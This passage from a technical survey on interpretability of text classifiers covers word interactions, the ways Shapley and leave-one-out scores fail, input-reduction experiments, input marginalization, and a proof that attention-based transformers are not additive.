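Redundancy can also hide synergy. Suppose the text mentions "a hot dog and a burger", and "burger" is enough by itself to show that the text is about food. Jiang and colleagues work out the expansion for this logic, "(A and B) or C":

$$f = x_A x_B + x_C - x_A x_B x_C$$

With all three words present, every leave-one-out score is zero. The second difference of "hot" and "dog" is also zero, because "burger" keeps the output at 1 with or without them. When "burger" is removed, "hot" and "dog" each have a leave-one-out score of 1, and their second difference is 1. The Shapley values are 1/6 for "hot", 1/6 for "dog" and 2/3 for "burger". They give every word a nonzero score but don't show that "hot" and "dog" work only as a pair.

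### The same Shapley values for opposite patterns

The Shapley values of "superb" and "brilliant" are ½ each, because whichever word comes first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. For "hot" and "dog", the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again gets ½. Two separate words worth ½ each get the same values:

| Two words with a total effect of 1 | f with one word | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
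|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Separate contributions | ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Both necessary | 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Better sampling cannot separate the two pairs, because these Shapley values are exact. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) explains that the Shapley value is the only linear method that divides each term m(T) equally among the members of T. Each word therefore gets 1/2 in both pairs: in the redundant pair, its own term of 1 plus half of the shared −1, and in the synergistic pair, half of the shared +1 with no term of its own. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the redundant table to show that Shapley values do not detect redundancy.

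The middle row is also the exact average of the other two, so a model whose output is half "either word" and half "both words" has a second difference of zero and looks additive. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) makes the general point that the interaction measured in game theory is synergy minus redundancy, so equal amounts of the two cancel. This cancellation matters for understanding how the model works inside, but not for predicting its output when words are missing, because the two halves do add up to an additive model.

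Leave-one-out scores distinguish the three rows only if the reader knows that the total effect is 1. Otherwise, scores of 0 and 0 could also come from two irrelevant words, and scores of 1 and 1 could also come from two words that each add 1 independently.

This matters to anyone who uses an explanation to predict what a model will do. Delaunay gave four language models explanations of another model's decisions and asked them what that model would do if some code words were missing. When the rule required both words and only one was present, the strongest model predicted none of the ten cases correctly from single-word scores. It predicted all ten when the explanation also gave the sign of the pair interaction. A second model improved to nine out of ten, and the other two hardly improved.

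Larger groups have the same problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a non-additive example with d features in which each feature gets 1/d of the output, regardless of the feature's value.

### Sign reversal

For "not good", let the output be the log-odds that a review is positive:

| Words kept, S | f(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
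| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| both | −1.5 | −3 |

| Word | Leave-one-out, both present | Leave-one-out, other word gone | Gradient, both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| not | −3.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

"Good" scores −1, the difference between "not good" at −1.5 and "not" at −0.5. Adding "good" makes this review more negative because it gives "not" something to negate. The score is correct, but someone seeing it on a heatmap might conclude that the model has learned the wrong meaning of "good". Removing "not" raises the score to 2.

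The Shapley value of "good" is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5. The two methods give the word opposite signs because the Shapley value also includes the word's effect when "not" is missing.

The second difference is −3, although neither word can substitute for the other. This case differs from redundancy because the score of "good" changes from positive to negative, whereas a redundant word's score only shrinks toward zero when its duplicate is present.

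*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding interactions in long inputs, includes an example of the opposite case, "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. Masking "never" turns the model's output from positive to negative, so the positive score for "never" is reasonable. The one for "fails" is more confusing. Reversing every sign in the "not good" tables and replacing "good" with "fails" gives a rough picture. Alone, "fails" contributes −2, but after "never" its leave-one-out score is +1. The heatmap then shows "fails" as praise without indicating that this depends on "never".

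Interactions can show whether a model has learned negation. Janizek and colleagues compared two models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". In another sentence, DistilBERT's score for "painfully" was negative, but the word had a large positive interaction with "funny".

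In the most extreme case, each word completely reverses the other's effect. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are on, each has a leave-one-out score of −1, but removing one changes the other's score to +1. The Shapley values are both zero. Integrated gradients also gave each input zero, the same as when both inputs were off. The second derivatives at the point where both inputs are on were zero too, because the network had leveled off there. Integrated Hessians did find the negative interaction.

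### Probability or log-odds

An interaction that comes only from the output scale, like the one in the bag-of-words classifier, can be large. Take two words that each add 3 to the log-odds of an answer, starting from zero:

| Words kept | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| either one | 3 | 0.953 |
| both | 6 | 0.998 |

| Quantity | In log-odds | In probability |
|---|---|---|
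| Leave-one-out score of each word | 3 | 0.045 |
| Score once the other word is gone | 3 | 0.453 |
| Fall when both words go | 6 | 0.498 |
| Second difference | 0 | −0.408 |
| Gradient score of each word | 3 | 0.007 |

This model only adds the words' contributions, but the two words look redundant when measured in probability. Each has a leave-one-out score of 0.045, while removing both lowers the probability by 0.498, more than five times the sum of their scores. The gradient score is even smaller because it measures only the slope at a probability of 0.998, where the curve is almost flat.

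Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to score inputs against the logit. In one of their examples, an input that adds 50 to the logit by itself gets a probability score of 0.5. When two inputs add 100 each, the 0.5 is split between them, so each gets 0.25 even though it adds twice as much to the logit.

Computing leave-one-out scores from log-odds instead of probabilities changes their size but never their order. All the scores compare the same full text with a text that lacks one word, and log-odds rise whenever probability rises. So the word whose removal gives the lowest probability also gives the lowest log-odds.

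In a stroke case from Delaunay, the note describes "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", and the model gave a 0.987 probability that the patient needed immediate care. Removing any single word lowered this by less than 0.01. "Droop" scored 0.007, and "glasses", from a remark about reading glasses, had the third-highest score at 0.005. In log-odds these scores are roughly 0.44 and 0.33, and "glasses" is still third. Switching to log-odds restored a score of 3 in the two-word example. The much lower score for "droop" suggests that the stroke words are also redundant with one another before the model converts its result into a probability.

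Log-odds, however, exaggerate small changes in probability near 0 and 1. A change from 0.0005 to 0.002 makes no practical difference, but it raises the log-odds by about 1.4. This is a particular problem for synergy, where the output stays close to zero until both words are present. Using an interaction score that averages over many selections of words, Delaunay recovered 98% of two-word "either" rules in log-odds and 88% in probability. For "both" rules, the figures were 91% in log-odds and 100% in probability. On natural text, log-odds did not consistently improve the results.

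The models were not additive in log-odds either. On one task, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, Delaunay fitted additive surrogate models to the outputs on masked inputs. The median R squared was 0.03 in probability and 0.33 in log-odds. Both are low, though they are not directly comparable because they measure fit to different quantities.

For questions with more than two answers, Delaunay used the log-odds of the predicted answer against all the others combined, which avoids having to pick a reference answer. Unlike the log-odds between two answers, this quantity is not additive even if every answer's logit is a sum of word weights.

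Probability is easier to understand than log-odds. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) points out that multiplying the odds by five changes the risk by different amounts for different people. It raises a 10% risk to 36%, and a 50% risk to 83%. It makes sense to look for interactions in log-odds but report their effect in probability, along with the drop from removing several high-scoring words together. In the two-word example, reporting that removing either word lowers the probability by 0.045 and removing both lowers it by 0.498 is much more informative than giving only the two individual scores.

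### What the ranking test adds

Other sciences have the same difficulty with scales. In an example from *Discourse on measurement*, two influences on memory strength add up, but they appear to interact when researchers measure the probability of recall. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule. When researchers plot the effect of one factor as a line for each level of the other, some increasing change of scale can remove the interaction if the lines do not cross, but none can if they do.

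"Not good" is a crossing interaction because "good" raises the output when "not" is absent and lowers it when "not" is present. No increasing function of a sum of word weights can produce this pattern, because a word's score would always have the same sign as its weight. The genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* uses exclusive-or as its example of an interaction that, for the same reason, no change of scale can remove.

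Redundancy or synergy between two equally strong words can disappear when the output is rescaled. For redundancy, suppose the output is 0 with neither word, 1 with either word alone, and 1.001 with both. An increasing rescaling that keeps 0 and 1 fixed and moves 1.001 to 2 makes the model additive. For synergy, suppose the corresponding outputs are 0, 0.001, 0.001 and 1. An increasing rescaling that keeps 0 fixed, moves 0.001 to 1 and moves 1 to 2 also makes the model additive. We therefore cannot tell from the four outputs alone whether such words really interact or the output is just on a curved scale.

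With a third word, the ranking test can settle the question. It checks whether the remaining words change order when one is removed. In the table below, the first model adds log-odds of 3 for "superb", 3 for "brilliant" and 0.5 for "nice", and outputs a probability. The second model adds 1 if the text contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and separately adds 0.2 for "nice".

| Leave-one-out score | "brilliant", full text | "nice", full text | "brilliant", without "superb" | "nice", without "superb" |
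|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, in probability | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.348 | 0.018 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the first model, the score of "brilliant" rises twelvefold when "superb" is removed, but "brilliant" ranks above "nice" both before and after. In the second model, "brilliant" moves from below "nice" to above it. No additive model can reproduce this change in ranking, even if its output is rescaled by an increasing function. The test can still miss redundancy when more than two words can replace each other. If "wonderful" could also replace "brilliant" and "superb", removing "superb" would leave the scores of "brilliant" and "wonderful" at zero, and the ranking would change only after one of those two was also removed.

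## How importance scores change as words are removed one by one

Removing one word can change which of the others matters most. In 2018, Feng and colleagues studied this with a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. It tests the low-scoring words rather than the high-scoring ones that heatmaps highlight. If the low-scoring words do not matter, a researcher can delete them all without changing the prediction, and the words left should be the ones that scored highest at the start.

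### The algorithm and its results

The basic version has four steps:

1. Record the model's prediction for the full text, whether or not it is correct.
2. Score every remaining word by its effect on the probability of that prediction.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. If the prediction is still the same, return to step 2. Otherwise, put the last word back and stop.

Step 2 computes new scores each time, so the procedure never relies on an outdated ranking. Feng and colleagues used gradient scores here.

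Always deleting the lowest-scoring word may miss shorter results, so the researchers added a beam search. It follows several versions of the text at once and may delete any of the k lowest-scoring words, where k = max(1, min(5, L − 3)) and L is the number of words left. A ten-word question has five candidates for deletion, and a six-word question has three. Once four words remain, only the lowest-scoring word can be deleted.

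They tried the procedure on three tasks, each of which pairs a short text with something else. They shortened only the short text:

| Task | What the model does | Model | Shortened part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | finds the answer to a question in a paragraph | DrQA | question |
| SNLI | decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | BiMPM | hypothesis |
| VQA | answers a question about an image | Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | question |

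All three models process text with recurrent networks, the usual choice before BERT. On SQuAD, the prediction counted as unchanged only if the model selected exactly the same words in the paragraph.

The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". DrQA still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

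Feng and colleagues tested whether the reduced texts still made sense to people, using 200 correctly classified examples per task. One group of crowd workers saw the original texts and another saw the reduced ones. Workers also said whether they preferred each reduced text or one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred to random |
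|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

Workers showed almost no preference on SQuAD and SNLI, so the reduced texts looked nearly random to them. But "nonsensical" describes the reduced texts better in some tasks than in others. Accuracy on neutral pairs hardly fell, and workers still recognized most contradictions.

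Feng and colleagues also gave 50 reduced hypotheses from each SNLI class to a different network, the Decomposable Attention Model, which made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. Both models had probably learned some of the same shortcuts, because SNLI hypotheses contain words that give away the label even without the premise.

### "Broncos" and "advertisement"

One SQuAD paragraph mentions that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. Feng and colleagues show every step of the reduction for a question about the Broncos. DrQA predicts the start and end of the answer separately, so there are two confidences:

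| Question | Confidence (start, end) | Removed next |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
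| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The model answers "Stanford University" at every step. "Broncos" is the first word removed, although a person cannot answer the question without it. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the score, because the low score for "Broncos" correctly reflects that the model does not need the word. The model may still use team names, however. Stanford could be its default answer, and replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" might change it. Testing this would require replacing the name instead of deleting it.

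For another question from the same dataset, "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", the scores themselves change as words are removed. Feng and colleagues drew a new leave-one-out heatmap after each removal. At the second step, "advertisement" is the most important word, so someone who took that heatmap as a list of contributions would expect the prediction to depend on "advertisement" more than on any other word. But when Feng and colleagues removed the least important word, "advertisement" became the least important of the remaining words.

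Feng and colleagues use "second-order sensitivity" for how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. First-order sensitivity is how much the output changes. A heatmap shifts when the model has low first-order but high second-order sensitivity to the removed word. Removing word i changes the score of word j by −D(i, j), where D(i, j) is the second difference for the two words. D(i, j) can be large even if word i scores close to zero.

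Researchers had already found unstable heatmaps for images by searching for small changes to the image that would disturb the heatmap without changing the prediction. Feng and colleagues disturbed the heatmap just by deleting the word that seemed to matter least, without searching for a change that would have this effect. They end by calling for "interpretation beyond bag-of-word heatmap".

### Overconfidence or interaction?

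The main proposed explanation for the short reduced texts is overconfidence. Models are trained to give high probability to the correct answer on real examples, but not to be unsure about fragments. They can therefore be confident about inputs that belong to no class, known as rubbish examples. Overfitting late in training does not seem to be the cause, because versions of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data, including the early ones, gave similar results.

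A model can be overconfident on short texts without any interaction between words, so short reduced texts do not refute additivity. For example, the bag-of-words classifier from the first section only adds up word weights. It gave "a warm, funny but slow film" log-odds of 2.0, or a 0.88 probability of being positive. Input reduction first deletes "slow", which raises the probability to 0.94. It then deletes the words with zero weight, followed by "film" and "warm". That leaves "funny", with a probability of 0.85. Input reduction can delete even "funny", because the constant of 0.2 keeps the prediction positive for an empty text.

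If the output depends on a single sum of word weights, removing words never reorders the scores, so the surviving words must be those that scored highest at the start. This is true even with the beam search if three or fewer words are left, because the rule for k protects the three highest-scoring words until only three remain. Feng and colleagues report that the surviving words were not the ones that interpretation methods had marked as important. They give examples instead of a rate, but this is still better evidence of interaction than how few words survive.

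### How much the reordering proves

The change in the importance of "advertisement" would fail the ranking test for additivity. But the test is not conclusive on SQuAD, because the possible answers in the paragraph compete with each other, and each could have its own sum of word weights.

This is enough to move a word from the top to the bottom. Suppose a model chooses among answers A, B and C, and three words add fixed amounts to the log-odds:

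| | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | −1 |
| Word p | 3 | 0 |
| Word q | 0 | 3 |
| Word r | −3 | 3 |

If $z_B$ and $z_C$ are the two column sums, the probability of A is $1/(1 + e^{-z_B} + e^{-z_C})$. The leave-one-out scores in probability are:

| | All three words | Without r |
|---|---|---|
| $z_B$, $z_C$ | 2, 5 | 5, 2 |
| Probability of A | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Score of p | 0.607 | 0.089 |
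| Score of q | 0.089 | 0.607 |
| Score of r | 0 | |

Word r is the least important, and removing it leaves the probability of A unchanged, but the score of p then falls from highest to lowest. This happens even though no words interact in the log-odds. Removing r only changes A's main competitor from B to C, and p counts only against B.

Deleting a word shifts the positions of the words after it, which could also reorder the scores. The QuickBooks question is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

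The reordering shows that one heatmap cannot predict the next, which matters to anyone who wants to remove several words. It suggests that words interact inside the model but does not prove it. A recurrent network like DrQA is probably not additive, but a proper test would mask words instead of deleting them and track the log-odds between the answer and one fixed competitor. Sentiment analysis with two classes would be simpler still. Feng and colleagues report similar results from input reduction on sentiment analysis, though the shifting heatmap they show comes from SQuAD.

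### Teaching a model to be unsure

To reduce the overconfidence, Feng and colleagues trained their models further on the reduced texts. They used entropy, which is highest when a model considers all answers equally likely, and maximized

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here f(y | x) is the probability of the correct answer y for a normal example x, $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced example, H is the entropy, and λ is the weight of the second term. Training keeps the model accurate on normal examples and makes its predictions uncertain on reduced ones.

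| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced length, before → after | 2.27 → 4.97 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 2.30 → 2.87 |
| Model accuracy on full texts, before → after | 77.4 → 78.0 | 85.7 → 85.7 | 61.6 → 61.5 |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52, instead of to "did". Human accuracy on reduced texts rose from 31.7% to 51.6% on SQuAD and from 40.6% to 51.9% on VQA. The gains on SNLI were small, and accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 52.7% to 50.5%. Training on randomly shortened texts did not make the reduced texts longer, so the training fragments had to come from input reduction.

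This addresses overconfidence, and there is no particular reason to expect it to make heatmaps more stable. It could even create interactions, because a model that becomes confident only when enough of the question is present may need several words together, as in the "hot dog" example.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated input reduction with BERT and a larger pretrained model, XLNet. Across six datasets, questions with an average of 8 to 19 tokens shrank to between 1.1 and 2.7. Pretrained models might have been expected to need more of the question, because they tend to be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence is closer to how often they are right. On SQuAD, the most common reduced question was the empty string, at 40%. In those cases the model could find its answer from the paragraph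 alone, so we learn very little about how the words of the question combine.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that poor calibration does not explain the short inputs. This conclusion seems too strong, because good calibration on complete questions does not guarantee sensible confidence on two-word fragments. In 85% of SQuAD cases, BERT was more confident about the reduced question than about the original, though part of that increase comes from the procedure, which keeps the versions with the highest confidence. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) also found that BERT-type models keep many of their predictions, with high confidence, on sentences altered so much that they are no longer valid, and that calibrating the models did not help.

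The evidence that the fragments carry useful information is more convincing. A model trained on one dataset did much better on questions reduced by a model from another dataset than on randomly shortened ones, closing 46.6% of the gap to full questions. The entropy penalty also lowered F1 by an average of 2.7 points on datasets the model had not trained on, compared with 0.2 on its own dataset, though the loss varied a lot between datasets. The penalty produces fragments that people understand better, but the model may lose cues that it was right to use.

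Reduced texts sometimes still make sense. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to a BERT model that judges sentiment toward a particular target, such as the service in a restaurant. Most of the reduced texts it discusses were meaningful enough to help explain the model's errors.

Much longer prompts can also be shortened. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) pruned ordinary text prompts for language models and could shorten more than 99.5% of them, by 23.8 tokens on average, without changing the continuation. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts with worked examples while preserving the content of the output. The share removed was 85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B but only 51.7% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Several examples that teach the same thing would be redundant in the sense used here, but, as with the bag-of-words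 classifier, the amount removed cannot show this by itself.

### Replacing confidence with nearest neighbors

If a model's confidence is unreliable, word importance can be measured another way without changing the model. Wallace and colleagues stored the internal representations of all the training examples at each layer of a network. For a new text, their method finds the 75 most similar training examples at each layer. The conformity score is the percentage of these neighbors that belong to the predicted class, and a word's importance is the fall in conformity when that word is removed. Classifying by neighbors barely reduced accuracy, from 86.7% to 86.6% for a recurrent network on film reviews.

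In film-review sentences averaging 20 words, the new conformity heatmaps highlighted an average of 3.65 words, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for the gradient score. Wallace and colleagues also tested 66 positive sentences in which "terribly" strengthened words such as "impressive". They ranked the words in each sentence from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 by gradient and 1.68 by ordinary leave-one-out, so both usually ranked it as the most negative word, but its average rank by conformity was 7.9.

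They take this as a sign that conformity gives better explanations, because "terribly" is not negative in these sentences. But an ordinary leave-one-out score measures exactly how removing a word changes the model's confidence. If removing "terribly" raises that confidence, the word was lowering it, however odd that looks to a reader. The conformity score instead measures whether the training data still support the prediction.

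Their results on SNLI are more persuasive because they compare the scores with words already known to give away the label. "Tall", which signals the neutral label, had an average importance rank of 1.09 by conformity and 2.61 by confidence. For "competition", the ranks were 2.33 and 5.56.

Wallace and colleagues also tried calibrating the model's confidence by rescaling it, but the explanations did not improve. With two classes, this rescaling divides all log-odds by the same number, so it cannot change the order of leave-one-out scores.

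Replacing f with conformity does not solve redundancy, as the paper acknowledges, because the method still removes one word at a time. If a review expresses praise in four different ways, removing any one of them leaves the neighbors nearly the same, and sometimes no word gets a noticeable score.

### The objection that removal creates unnatural text

All of these experiments test a model on text with words missing, which it may never have seen in training. A change in output could therefore come from the strangeness of the text rather than the loss of the word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the predicted probability of positive sentiment from 0.979 to 0.890, so the comma gets an importance score of 0.089.

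Harbecke and Alt (2020) independently made the same objection in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. They imagine a classifier that labels ungrammatical text negative. It rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting almost any word would make the sentence ungrammatical and therefore negative. Every word in a positive review could get a high score, and every word in a negative review a score of zero, regardless of what the word means.

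Both papers propose marginalizing over plausible replacements instead:

$$f(N \text{ without } i) \approx \sum_{w} p(w \mid \text{other words})\; f(N \text{ with } w \text{ in place of } i)$$

BERT supplies the probability of each replacement word. Replacing the comma with "not" would lower the probability of the positive class to 0.457, but BERT gives that replacement a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. Input marginalization gave neutral words an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when the researchers replaced words with the padding token.

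Harbecke and Alt's scores differed considerably from deletion scores, with an average correlation of 0.60 on a task similar to SNLI, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The low correlation for grammar makes sense, since deleting a word directly changes what the model has to judge.

Hase and colleagues make a stronger version of the objection. They accept that the replacement caused the drop in that model's confidence, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. If the model never saw inputs like the altered ones in training, its output on them may depend on arbitrary things like its random initialization.

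Longpre and colleagues trained pairs of BERT models that differed only in the random seed and compared the models' reduced questions. The average word overlap was 57%, compared with 14% for random reductions, so the fragments mostly reflect something the models have in common. But only about a third of the reduced questions were identical, so chance also plays a considerable role.

Hase and colleagues recommend adding shortened copies of the training examples, with random words removed and the correct label kept. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points. The method is nearly the opposite of Feng and colleagues' entropy training, which teaches the model to be unsure about fragments. Which is better depends on whether a fragment still contains enough evidence for an answer, as randomly chosen fragments sometimes do.

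### Does replacing words work better than deleting them?

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that input marginalization is better than plain leave-one-out. The original evaluation had used BERT twice, once to compute the scores and again to replace the high-scoring words and see how fast confidence fell. They reproduced marginalization's advantage on that test, but it reversed when they deleted the words instead, so each method did better on the test that removed words the way it did. On film reviews, marginalization scored 0.492 against 0.507 for leave-one-out (lower is better) when BERT replaced the words, but 0.473 against 0.424 when they were deleted.

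They therefore turned to tests that avoid this bias. In one, they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of words from every film review and retrained the classifier. A larger drop in accuracy means the deleted words were more useful to the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out and to 76.2% with marginalization, compared with 89.2% when random words were deleted. When 20% or 30% of words were deleted, the two methods did not differ significantly. Leave-one-out also matched the words people had marked as important better overall.

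Marginalization gives very predictable words low scores even when the classifier depends on them. If BERT gives the original word a probability p, that word contributes p · f(N) to the average, so a score measured in probability cannot exceed 1 − p. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so its score is at most 0.0003 however the classifier uses it. When Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's final layer, the scores for such predictable words stayed near zero. This is a serious problem for fixed phrases, because if a model needs every word of a phrase, marginalization may not count the phrase's effect at all, while leave-one-out counts it several times.

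They also found that deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on SNLI and 1.1 on a reading task with long texts. Deleting about half of the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Filling the gaps with BERT improved LIME's scores in the retraining tests, but not their agreement with people. Natural replacements seem to help when many words are missing, but not when only one is.

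In the 2018 experiments, the objection is strongest at the end of a reduction. When a seven-word question has shrunk to "did", the input is very different from anything the model saw in training, so the model's confidence is weak evidence of how it handles normal questions. The reversal of "advertisement" happened within the first two deletions from a nine-word question, where unfamiliar input is a weaker explanation. It is still possible, since even replacing a comma changed the output by 0.089. Repeating the experiment on a model trained with shortened texts, as Hase and colleagues recommend, would help separate the effect of unfamiliar input from that of word interactions, because fragments would then resemble its training data.

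## Why attention does not add up word contributions

The input reduction experiments did not settle whether words interact inside a model or whether the model just behaves unreliably on fragments. The design of the transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and most current language models, gives a separate reason to expect interactions. Transformers combine words through a mechanism called attention, which averages over them.

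### Attention as a weighted average

An attention layer updates the vector of each token using the vectors of the other tokens:

1. From each token's current vector, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors.
2. It compares the query of the token it is updating with the key of every token, using a dot product. The result is one attention score per token.
3. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. This operation, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
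4. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

Attention weights sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. If three words have equal scores, each has a weight of 1/3. Adding a fourth word with the same score lowers each weight to 1/4, so the first three words each contribute a quarter less. In a bag-of-words model, their contributions would stay the same.

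The layer then adds this average to the token's own vector and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network. Most models run several attention heads in parallel in each layer and stack many layers. A classifier computes its answer from the final vector of one token. This is a special token at the start of the text in BERT and the last token in GPT-2, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

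### The proof with one repeated word

Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer without information about word positions cannot equal an additive model, except in trivial cases. Their additive model may give a word a different weight at each position:

$$f(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

The theorem requires only that some token τ has a nonzero weight at some position j after the first. Under that condition, no choice of parameters lets the transformer reproduce f on all texts up to the maximum length.

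The proof compares a text of j − 1 copies of τ with a text of j copies. The additive model's outputs for the two texts differ by $w_j(\tau)$, which is not zero. In the transformer, all copies start with the same embedding, so they have the same query, key and value. With k copies, each gets an attention weight of 1/k, so the weighted average of their values is the same vector for any k. The rest of the layer depends only on this average and the token's own embedding, which also doesn't change with k. The transformer therefore gives both texts the same output, which contradicts the additive model. With several heads, the same argument applies to each head.

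The proof extends to many layers by induction. If all tokens enter a layer with identical vectors, they also leave it with identical vectors, and these do not depend on the number of copies. The same then holds for every later layer, up to the classifier. The proof also covers GPT-2, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because the third copy averages three identical vectors instead of k and gets the same result. The only additive functions such a transformer can represent are constants and functions of the first token alone.

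This theorem covers all possible texts, including repetitive ones, so it does not rule out leave-one-out scores that add up on the single text a heatmap explains. Suppose that text has 20 different words, and each word's value vector has a 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere. The average of these vectors then has a positive number in the slot of every word present. The feed-forward network can convert any positive number in a slot into that word's fixed weight, regardless of the text's length. This transformer is additive for every way of deleting words from that text, even though it gives "perfect perfect" and "perfect" the same output.

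The effect of removing a word also depends on how it is removed. Deleting the word or blocking attention to it changes the attention weights on the other words. Masking it keeps the text at the same length, and if the mask token has the same attention score as the word it replaces, the other weights do not change. Within one layer, the average is then a sum divided by a constant.

### Positions and special tokens

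The proof's main restriction is that it omits positional embeddings. BERT and GPT-2 learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding, so two copies of "perfect" in the same input enter the first layer with different vectors.

Many newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which change the attention scores according to the distance between tokens but don't change the value vectors. The proof still works because an average of identical vectors is the same whatever the weights are. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that when a text repeats a single token, all positions have the same vector within each layer of a model with rotary embeddings, but not in a model with learned positions. The theorem therefore fits models like Llama better than the three models Leemann and colleagues tested it on.

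The proof also covers only texts made up entirely of τ, while real inputs usually begin with a special token. If that token's attention score equals that of "perfect", its weight is 1/2 with one copy of "perfect", 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) uses a beginning-of-sequence token in this way to preserve a count through the softmax.

The special token still does not make the output additive, because each further copy of a word changes the weights less, whereas in a linear model the hundredth "perfect" has to count as much as the second. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a token repeats after a fixed beginning, the vector of the last copy approaches the vector of a single copy on its own. This result covers rotary embeddings. *Transformers need glasses! Information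 over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem, that repeating the last token once more matters less and less as the text grows, provided that positional information fades with distance.

### Does the theorem survive positional embeddings?

Leemann and colleagues accept that positional embeddings could in theory let a transformer distinguish texts of different lengths. But they argue that the feed-forward network would have to undo the softmax for every possible input. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, and a network of BERT's size can represent far fewer input-output pairs. They conclude that positional embeddings can be neglected.

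This argument fails because a network does not need to store a separate answer for each input if a simple rule covers them all. The same counting would imply that no network of this size could learn any rule about long texts, but transformers clearly do learn such rules.

In this case the rule is to multiply the average word weight by the number of words. A one-layer transformer like GPT-2 can do this if every attention weight is 1/n and one number in each value vector is the word's weight. Attention then outputs the average weight x, and the last token's positional embedding gives the length n. The feed-forward network can multiply the two with one hidden unit for each possible length m:

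$$\text{ReLU}\big(m(x + B) - M(1 - \delta_m)\big)$$

Here δ_m is 1 if the text has m words and 0 otherwise, B is at least the absolute value of any average weight, and M is a large constant. Only the unit for the correct length is active, and it outputs n(x + B). Subtracting nB leaves nx, the sum of the word weights. For texts of up to 30 words, this takes 30 hidden units, while a BERT layer has 3,072. The construction leaves out normalization layers, but it shows that the theorem does not extend to learned positions in general.

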